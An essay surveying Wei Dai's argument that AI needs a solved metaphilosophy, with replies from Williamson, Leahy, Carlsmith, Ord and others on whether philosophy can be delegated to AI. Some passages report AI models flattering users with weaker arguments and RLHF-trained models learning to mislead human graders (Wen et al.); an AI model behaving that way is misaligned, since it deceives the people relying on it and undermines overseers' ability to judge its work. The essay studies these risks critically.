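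This is why Dai doubts that machine learning can easily copy philosophy. A model might learn B from examples, and its builders could then search for the arguments it rates highest. But there are few examples of A to learn from, and C leaves no direct record. If someone in 1985 had trained a model on philosophers' verdicts and searched for the best argument about Newcomb's problem, they would probably have found a polished defence of two-boxing. Dai does not see how anyone could be confident that leaving out A and C would be safe in the long run.

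A commenter proposed building many models of philosophical reasoning, testing them against human reasoning that wasn't used to build them, and acting only on conclusions that most of the models rated acceptable. Dai answered that all the models might fail on a kind of problem nobody knew to test. For example, nobody would have tested them on Newcomb's problem before Newcomb thought of it. Dai's main alternative is to protect the people who do philosophy while they continue their work, until someone understands philosophy.

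### Is the method easier than the problems?

Some readers doubted that working on metaphilosophy would help. One compared Dai to a person who cannot understand mathematics and decides to work on metamathematics instead. Another pointed out that walking is much easier than programming a robot to walk. Dai replied that people already know how to do philosophy, only slowly, so the robot comparison is weak evidence of how hard it is to describe what they do. He added that an AI with a good decision theory could solve a complicated decision problem that its programmers barely understood.

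Dai's reply shows that a general method can be easier to find than a particular answer, but not that philosophy has such a method. The commenter who brought up the robot described a more concrete route. A community of philosophers would solve many problems in a technically precise way and, in doing so, find "generators", such as a way to translate a new problem into one of a few standard forms and solve it in that form. If they also had good reasons to trust the generators on new problems, they would have solved metaphilosophy. Dai thought his position was close to the commenter's, though he gave more weight to other routes.

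Others have tried to describe the method directly. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* describes philosophy as dividing reality as a whole into separate fields of study, and finds the same "algorithm of philosophical reasoning" in research that has no settled framework. A commenter on Dai's later post *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) offered an informal standard by which a good answer is intuitive, consistent and parsimonious after enough reflection. The commenter hoped to express this in a mathematical theory of agents, using a preference for simple hypotheses to represent parsimony.

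This standard is probably the closest these discussions come to a first sketch of a white box. But intuition and parsimony often conflict. A simple theory of population ethics may imply Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, and the standard does not specify how much simplicity would outweigh one unacceptable result.

### Philosophy as one science among others

The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks philosophers exaggerate how unusual their subject is. He argues in *Armchair Philosophy* (2019) that philosophy, like mathematics, is a science but not a natural one. Mathematicians prove theorems without experiments, but they rely on axioms they cannot prove. Bertrand Russell argued in 1907 that mathematicians believe their axioms because the consequences seem true. Williamson thinks philosophers can argue in the same way for a theory whose few simple principles explain many separate facts.

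Williamson also thinks philosophers underestimate their progress because they expect science to keep discovering universal laws, when it often advances by building better models. A biologist who wonders why species have two sexes, for instance, can model a species with three and see what goes wrong. Philosophers likewise have much better models of knowledge and meaning than they had in 1950, and computer scientists and linguists use them. In *Is Philosophy a Science?*, a lecture for the Royal Institute of Philosophy's centenary, he added that philosophers of language and linguists often work on the same questions, so if the linguists are making progress on them, the philosophers presumably are too.

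*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, considers what Williamson's view would mean for AI. If philosophers and scientists use similar methods, an AI that can do science should be able to do philosophy too. If philosophy advances in small steps and does not depend on rare geniuses, many copies of the AI can work on it in parallel. The AI's builders would then need no special algorithm for philosophy. The author nevertheless thought Dai was more likely to be right than Williamson.

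One commenter replied that Solomonoff induction formalizes science and that logic and set theory formalize mathematics. The commenter said that both formalizations are far from perfect, but that philosophy has nothing remotely like them. The post's author had attributed the same argument to Dai in an earlier discussion.

Set theory lets mathematicians derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics from a short list of axioms, in steps that a computer can check. Solomonoff induction predicts the next item in a sequence of data from the universal prior, which Dai's maximizer also uses. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) defends this method as a formal account of inductive reasoning. If the data are zeros and ones from a process that a program can describe in L bits, the squared errors in the predicted probabilities have an expected total of at most about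 0.35 × L, even over an infinite sequence. Philosophy has no such theorem, and philosophers do not agree on how to measure error.

Solomonoff induction is imperfect because it rules out uncomputable worlds from the start. Dai raised this problem as early as 2005, in *is induction unformalizable?*

Williamson's point about axioms further weakens the contrast between mathematics and philosophy. A computer can check each step from the axioms, but mathematicians still choose the axioms by judgement, much as philosophers choose theories. Dai could fairly answer that this only shows how much harder the philosophical part of mathematics is to formalize than the rest.

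Some of this dispute is about the word "philosophy". If it means whatever people have no method for, as Dai suggests, then a question stops being philosophy as soon as someone finds a method, and Williamson's successes no longer count. But Dai and Williamson also disagree about the questions that remain. Williamson's method is to choose a theory by how well it explains the facts. For that, people need to agree on enough of the facts, and in Newcomb's problem they don't. One commenter on the 2026 post was baffled by a man who admitted that one-boxers leave with more money on average and still argued for taking both boxes. Another explained that some two-boxers don't regard a fully predictable choice as free, so they ignore the possibility that their choice is fully predictable and use whatever freedom they have to take the extra $1,000.

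### Perhaps there is no correct way

Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI safety company Conjecture, raised a more radical doubt in the comments on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*. He thought it plausible that there is no "correct" metaphilosophy and that people just make things up according to their assumptions and surroundings. On this view, philosophy can still be good in the way a training algorithm for neural networks can. No algorithm is best for every problem, but some work better on the problems people care about. Another commenter objected that nobody can specify which problems people care about without already relying on some metaphilosophy.

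Dai called Leahy's suggestion "definitely a possibility" and wished that more people would study it. If Leahy is right, looking for *the* correct algorithm for philosophy is meaningless. Builders could still write an algorithm, but they would be choosing it, because there would be no right choice for even a cleverer AI to discover.

Another commenter concluded that if some questions have no right answers, people need to decide which approaches to them they endorse before handing the questions over to agents smarter than themselves. The commenter thought this was urgent and that mainstream work on intent alignment, which aims to make an AI try to do what its users want, did not address it. Leahy found this reasonable but thought the best first step was to buy more time. The commenter's point is a good one, because an AI that favors simple theories and one that favors ordinary intuitions could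 reach opposite conclusions about how many people there should be.

When a commenter described philosophy as a social process that one can study like any other, Dai replied that he was mainly interested in how philosophical reasoning "ideally ought to work". He cited the popularity of two-boxing among professional philosophers as a sign that people often fail to recognise good philosophy. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 39% favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one. A two-boxer could make the same complaint about one-boxers, so Dai needs a standard that does not assume his own answer.

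It is hard to see where that standard would come from, because Dai's 2013 essay tried to explain words like "ought", and there he said his own standard for them was doing philosophy. The commenter suggested a way out of this circle. Programmers can write a crude compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run) and use it to build a better one. People could similarly use a rough theory of what they ought to do to improve their philosophy, then use the better philosophy to improve the theory. This could work, but only if people can use the rough version to find its mistakes. The maximizer cannot start this process because it judges every new prior by its old one.

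### Philosophy without feedback

Leahy also argued that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they regularly check them against reality. Physicists build particle accelerators to test their ideas, and he thought anyone who wants to understand the human condition has to do something comparable, such as founding an institution. He expected to learn more philosophy by building a company than by thinking hard in isolation. When Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify, Leahy answered that acting in the world had taught him more about practical decisions and his own values than reading or thinking could have in the same time.

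Dai gave a fuller answer in a later discussion, after another user took up Leahy's argument. He thought people do make progress without constant feedback, but very slowly, and that a lack of clear, quick feedback may be what makes a problem philosophical. His example was what he should value for its own sake. The user replied that cultural evolution and natural selection supply some feedback even there, and that the choice among the values they allow is probably arbitrary. Dai asked what feedback supported that claim. He compared the position to logical positivism, whose followers held that a statement about the world has meaning only if observation can verify it, even though observation cannot verify that principle.

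The user pointed out that there is no consensus that philosophical methods have ever solved a major long-standing problem. Dai replied that when he or others seemed to make progress, it looked more like what philosophers ordinarily do than like getting feedback from reality. The user then quoted some of Dai's reasoning, including his remarks about how long philosophers have worked without final solutions and what humans seem to value, and said this already counted as using feedback. If so, they barely disagreed, but "feedback" had become broad enough to include much of armchair philosophy.

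In the narrower sense, feedback leaves some philosophical disputes unresolved. A programmer could run Newcomb's problem a million times with simple programs as players, and the programs written to one-box would finish richer. Two-boxers already accept that, so the experiment would not change their minds. The user hoped that artificial brains would eventually let people test which physical features produce conscious experience. Dai expected some people to reply that those features produce only *reports* of experience.

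Leahy's point is stronger as advice about building an AI than as a claim about what philosophy can achieve. A written algorithm for philosophy would still be possible, but it should not rely on argument alone for long. It would need to seek evidence wherever a question allows it, and to recognise questions that no experiment will help answer.

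## Whether the philosophy can be left to AI systems

The main objection to Dai's argument is that, even if nobody can yet write down how philosophy works, people could first build AI that does what they want and then ask it to do the philosophy. Dai had already met versions of this objection among people in AI safety when he wrote *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*.

Dai described in that post how he came to the subject. He took up science at about 10 and the philosophy of science at 15. At 20 he thought that probability theory and the universal prior offered an elegant solution to the philosophy of science. At 25 he asked where probability theory comes from, which led him to decision theory. At 35 he asked where decision theory comes from, which led him to philosophers and the way they argue. Each step looked obvious to him, yet he estimated that 90 to 99% of the people who had come that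 far did not take the next one. Taken literally, that estimate implies that between one person in ten thousand and one in a hundred million would take all four steps from science to metaphilosophy.

By age 45, Wei Dai wanted to know why so few people in AI safety had reached the same conclusion. He described four he knew of, mostly from private conversations. Person A expects the first human-level AI to gain a big lead and, if it is aligned, to upload human minds quickly and leave the philosophy to them. Person B has an unpublished idea for making AI good at philosophy but is too busy to write it up. Person C thinks about the subject in spare moments. Person D agrees that it is important and neglected but is better at intent alignment.

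Only A and B have a reason to think the problem will be manageable. A's plan is a version of the black-box approach, and it fails if several developers are about equally far along or if uploading takes too long. B may be right, but nobody else can check. C and D have chosen to do something else.

Connor Leahy answered in the comments that metaphilosophy is important but less urgent than preventing extinction within a few years. Dai replied that, from a selfish point of view, he was a bit more scared of surviving into a dystopia run by an AI that is aligned only in a narrow technical sense. He also thought that metaphilosophy was the AI-related work least likely to do harm.

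Philosophical work on AI has received more money since then. Weinberg (2026), in *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives*, reported a $5.3 million donation to the London School of Economics for a group that will mainly study the challenges of transformative AI. The group's announced subjects include value and rational choice, which Dai cares about, but not how to make an AI good at philosophy.

### What AI could do for philosophers

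The most cautious way to delegate philosophy to AI is to use it as an assistant that maps arguments and never acts on its own philosophical views. The AI Impacts essay *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* defends this role. It argues that foreseeable language models will probably not produce interesting philosophy by themselves, but can already help organise what philosophers have written.

Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, describes Pensatura, a prototype he is developing with Caleb Ontiveros. It records each argument's premises and a claim about how they support the conclusion, and users can challenge that claim separately. It also separates what an author argued from later improvements. For arguments that someone has put into formal language, it uses Lean, a program that checks proofs.

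Newcomb's problem shows the limits of such checking. Lean can confirm that if a player should always choose the option that pays more whatever the boxes hold, she should take both boxes. One-boxers reject that premise, and Lean cannot determine whether they are right. Still, an assistant that showed two people exactly where they disagree would save them a lot of time.

Such an assistant is less neutral than it looks, because it has to decide which objections belong on the map. Clay's stated ambition also goes beyond mapping to "philosophy on demand", with judgements good and quick enough to inform important decisions.

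Matthew Adelstein, a blogger on ethics, defends much bolder delegation to AI. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a July 2026 guest essay for Forethought written as Bentham's Bulldog, he put the odds at about 60% that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Even if that proves impossible, he thought AIs would probably get closer to those answers than humans.

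He gave three reasons for optimism. First, philosophy needs no laboratory, so it could advance quickly once there are many capable AIs. Second, humans know things they cannot verify even though evolution never selected them for philosophy, so builders who aim directly at philosophical ability should do better than evolution did. Third, superintelligent AIs will be able to invent better schemes for doing philosophy than anyone has thought of so far.

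The case for optimism about AI depends mostly on the argument from human knowledge, but some of that argument's examples support it better than others. Nobody doubts that stars still exist after they pass beyond the visible universe, or that no leprechaun appeared in the author's bedroom two minutes ago to make soup. But he also claims to know the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erase her memory of any earlier waking, and ask her how likely heads is. "Thirders" like him answer 1/3, because over many repetitions a third of the wakings follow heads. "Halfers" answer 1/2, because the coin is fair and she learns nothing new by waking. Some halfers are just as sure of their answer. Optimism about AI requires that people can know the answers to questions like Sleeping Beauty, and the examples everyone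 agrees on don't show that they can.

The other two reasons are weaker. Speed helps only if the AI is moving toward correct answers, and philosophy is fast because it doesn't rely on experiments, which also makes its mistakes hard to catch. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that designing a better scheme might require the ability the scheme is supposed to produce.

### Ladders and constitutions

Philosophical skill may be a side effect of general intelligence. Bentham's Bulldog is unsure, because careful reasoning may only make a mind's beliefs consistent without correcting its wrong starting points. Dai's maximizer with the universal prior is an extreme case. If AIs merely become very sharp versions of today's philosophers, he expects sensible decisions but also the loss of most of the future's potential value, since today's philosophers disagree on the hard questions.

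He therefore described two deliberate methods. The first, which he calls the escalating ladder, relies on people's ability to recognise better philosophy than they can write. Many readers can see that Derek Parfit was an excellent philosopher, for example, though they couldn't match him. Human philosophers would grade AIs on how well they reason, and developers would use the grades to make an AI somewhat better than the graders. That AI would grade the next one, and so on. Developers could also build several ladders and trust the conclusions they converge on.

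Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought, doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works as well as it needs to. One reason to doubt it is that later rounds may inherit the errors of earlier ones. If each round had a 5% chance of rewarding a subtly bad habit of reasoning that all later rounds inherit, the chance of getting through 20 rounds without one would be 0.95^20, or about 36%. Running several ladders would help only if their errors were independent, which is unlikely if they all begin with philosophers who share a mistake.

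The other method comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or broad policies for forming beliefs. One AI might give more weight to intuitions, and another to simple theories. The developers would see which AI did best in mathematics, science and forecasting, where they can check the answers, and then ask it the philosophical questions.

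This is the better of the two plans because some of the results can be checked against reality. But the tests can only select for habits that affect test results. Two AIs could forecast equally well while holding opposite views about the Repugnant Conclusion. Dai's maximizer could also pass the tests and still be unable to doubt its prior. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that success in ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions.

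In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, thinks that sufficiently advanced AIs will probably become *capable* of the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. He worries more about whether they will be *disposed* to do it. An AI might know which of two arguments is better and still give its user the more flattering one. He thinks AIs will need philosophy because they will have to extend human concepts to a world very different from this one. He does not think their values need to be exactly right, because he does not want to put an AI in charge of the universe. Carlsmith sees the problem of disposition as one more case of getting AIs to use abilities they have, though possibly a harder one because ethics is so difficult to evaluate.

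### Why Dai expects philosophy to fall behind

Dai doubts that AI systems will become capable of doing philosophy in time. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he pointed to two of his posts, *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* and *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), as explanations of his pessimism. He wrote the second when image generators were notorious for drawing people with six fingers.

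Image generators struggled with hands partly because good pictures of hands made up a small share of their training data. Good philosophy is scarce too, and a lot of bad writing is also called philosophy. But anyone can spot a sixth finger, anatomists understand hands, and developers can photograph more of them. Dai saw no such remedies for philosophy. Image generators have since become much better at hands, which fits his comparison, because developers were fixing a fault that everyone could see.

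Dai has also argued that people are poor judges of their own philosophical ideas. In *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025), he recalled an internship in a software company's cryptography department. Someone elsewhere in the company had invented a random-number generator and refused to use an established one. Dai had no experience breaking such things, but he quickly found a way to predict its output, and the inventor gave up. Many experiences like this teach cryptographers to distrust their own designs. Philosophical theories can seldom be refuted so clearly, because when a critic shows that a theory has an ugly implication, its author can accept the implication and keep the theory.

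This is a serious problem for the ladder, because humans do the first round of grading. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) studied models trained on human approval. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge the answers the models gave to reading questions and the computer programs they wrote. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong work rose by 24.1% on the questions and 18.3% on the programs. The researchers could measure this because the tasks had known right answers. A philosopher with weeks to spare might do better than someone with ten minutes, but if she were fooled, nobody could find out by checking her judgment against a known answer.

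In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a thread of brief notes, Dai suggested that defending people against AI persuasion may itself require solving metaphilosophy. Presumably this is because we can't tell a good argument from a merely persuasive one without knowing what makes an argument good. He thought solving metaphilosophy could take at least several decades, judging by metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics.

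Commercial pressure makes the delay worse. Customers will complain the same day if a company's AI writes broken code, but few will complain if it makes a well-worded mistake in population ethics. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) lists problems that Dai had spent years trying to get others to notice, including the need for philosophically competent AI. Forethought, which covered the same theme in a June 2026 interview with Dai, describes "illegible problems" as crucial issues that almost nobody is paying attention to. Moorhouse and Dai also discussed whether the wisdom of the leading AIs must lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

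### The evidence so far

AI systems are clearly further ahead in mathematics than in philosophy. *Those OpenAI Math Results* (Weinberg 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026, with 337 results on open problems. The average result took about three hours of computing. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz thought the manuscripts were so badly written that nobody could read them without help from AI, though she still expected to learn a lot from them. Mathematicians can put up with this because a proof checker can confirm a proof that people find unreadable, but an unreadable argument about ethics would be of little use.

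Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. That supports Dai's prediction in general terms, though philosophy is only a small part of what they mean by open-ended work.

Decision theory offers a closer test. *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) contains two kinds of questions for language models. Some have answers that every decision theorist accepts, such as what a given theory recommends in a given case. Others ask which choice is right in cases where experts disagree. Models that did better on the first kind tended to favour evidential decision theory more on the second. This theory treats a choice as evidence about the world and recommends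 one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

A one-boxer like Dai might take this as a sign that competence leads to the right view. A two-boxer could answer that the models learned it from the internet, where many people favor one-boxing. The dataset can show that models are getting better at applying the theories, but nobody can use it to score the models' choice between theories without first taking a side. The models are also two years old, which is a long time in this field.

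In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett and put ten questions to both the model and Dennett. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work tried to pick his answer out of five, and they succeeded 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. So even a very old model could often pass for a particular philosopher, but that shows skill at imitation more than at finding the truth.

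Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, describes a three-year study in which Yibo Meng and colleagues asked 16 philosophers to assess anonymized answers to philosophical questions. As the participants came to recognise AI's formal competence, they also "sharpened the boundaries" around what they counted as genuine philosophy. They may have learned to distinguish fluent prose from good philosophy, or they may have changed their criteria so that AI would still fall short. Either way, a ladder would depend on graders whose standards shift while they are grading. The study is small and provides more evidence about philosophers than about AI.

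Bentham's Bulldog ranks current models above most undergraduates and below doctoral students, but that is one reader's impression. A better comparison may come from the *AI Philosophy Competition*, which invited essays written mainly by AI, each with a report on how it was produced. David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and other well-known philosophers are judging the essays, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027. An excellent winner would show that AI can write philosophy that experts admire, but it would not establish that the essay's conclusion is true, which is what concerns Dai.

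In *AI for Philosophy* (2026), David Strohmaier, who works on both AI and philosophy at Cambridge, expects AI systems to drive a significant part of philosophical research and welcomes the change. He also notes that journals already receive many AI-generated papers of dubious quality. If papers become easier to write but no easier to check, philosophers could end up with a larger literature and no clearer idea of which parts to believe.

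### The Long Self-Correction

*The Long (Self-)Correction*, a July 2026 post named for the alternative Dai prefers, argues that humans are currently too flawed to build very powerful AI, to oversee it, or to serve as the model for its values. The post lists eight flaws. People have no workable moral framework, are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and do not notice how bad they are. Much of their morality is a status game that discourages careful thought, and they rarely admit how much they want power and rank. Flattery, hero worship and plausible philosophy easily mislead them. They do not understand what philosophy is, so they do not know how to fix many of these flaws. They also fail to see how the flaws interact, so they put too much trust in partial solutions such as making AI obedient.

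Dai objects that calls for an AI pause leave open how long it should last and what people should do with the time. The Long Reflection has a purpose, but he thinks the idea suggests that people mainly need more time to think, or AIs that help them think. He wants people to change first, through a long process that may fail. He has hope because people seem to have made progress on these faults over the centuries, though nobody understands why.

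One commenter did not find that progress mysterious, and argued that machines made slavery less useful to the rich and cameras made it riskier for public figures to behave badly. If so, moral progress came from changes in incentives and could stop or reverse when the incentives change again. Another commenter thought the real bottleneck was large-scale coordination, without which nobody could carry out a Long Self-Correction. Dai had mentioned coordination only in a parenthesis, as one of the problems he was leaving out.

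Toby Ord, who set out the Long Reflection in *The Precipice* (2020), replied that he saw the two proposals as parts of the same thing. He had always imagined the reflection as a continuation of the messy process by which philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have improved morality over thousands of years. He confirmed that he meant it to happen before superintelligence. In the meantime, people would use narrower tools, such as theorem provers, and delay only the most radical technologies and choices.

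Ord and Dai still disagree about what should come first. Ord would first make humanity safe from catastrophe and then let it think, ideally for thousands of years. Dai believes that people cannot be safe until they have largely corrected themselves, because they might lock in an early mistake or become overconfident and stop thinking too soon. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. He was also unsure how to make "humans are bad at philosophy" a meaningful statement. This is a fair objection, since Dai has no agreed measure of good philosophy to compare humans with.

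Another objection applies to both proposals. One commenter argued that any process of reflection is only a proxy for what a person values, and that pursuing its results to the limit could be disastrous. The results might depend on whether the person read Western or Eastern philosophy first. The person might also be wrong about situations they have never experienced, like a student who trains for ten years to become a doctor and finds in the first month of work that he hates it.

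Someone replied that the values he would reach by a process he endorses *are* his true values. The commenter compared this to factoring a huge number. A person might search for a century by the best method she knows, find only the factors 2 and 7, and be wrong because she lacked one hint. She might also meet a hypnotist who convinces her that the answer is 2 × 2. The first person answered that a number has the same factors whatever method anyone uses to find them, while values may not exist independently in this way. This is again the difference between Yudkowsky's two calculators. Reflection can miss a person's true values only if those values exist apart from its result.

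Dai thinks it plausible that enough competent reflection would eventually answer such questions, and he wants people to find out before they do anything irreversible. The commenter suggested not pushing any set of values too far and starting with changes that almost everybody accepts, such as ending poverty. The commenter also tentatively proposed tying the future to the values of humanity in 2026, but admitted that if earlier civilizations had done the same with their values, they might have bound their descendants to the rule that wives obey their husbands.
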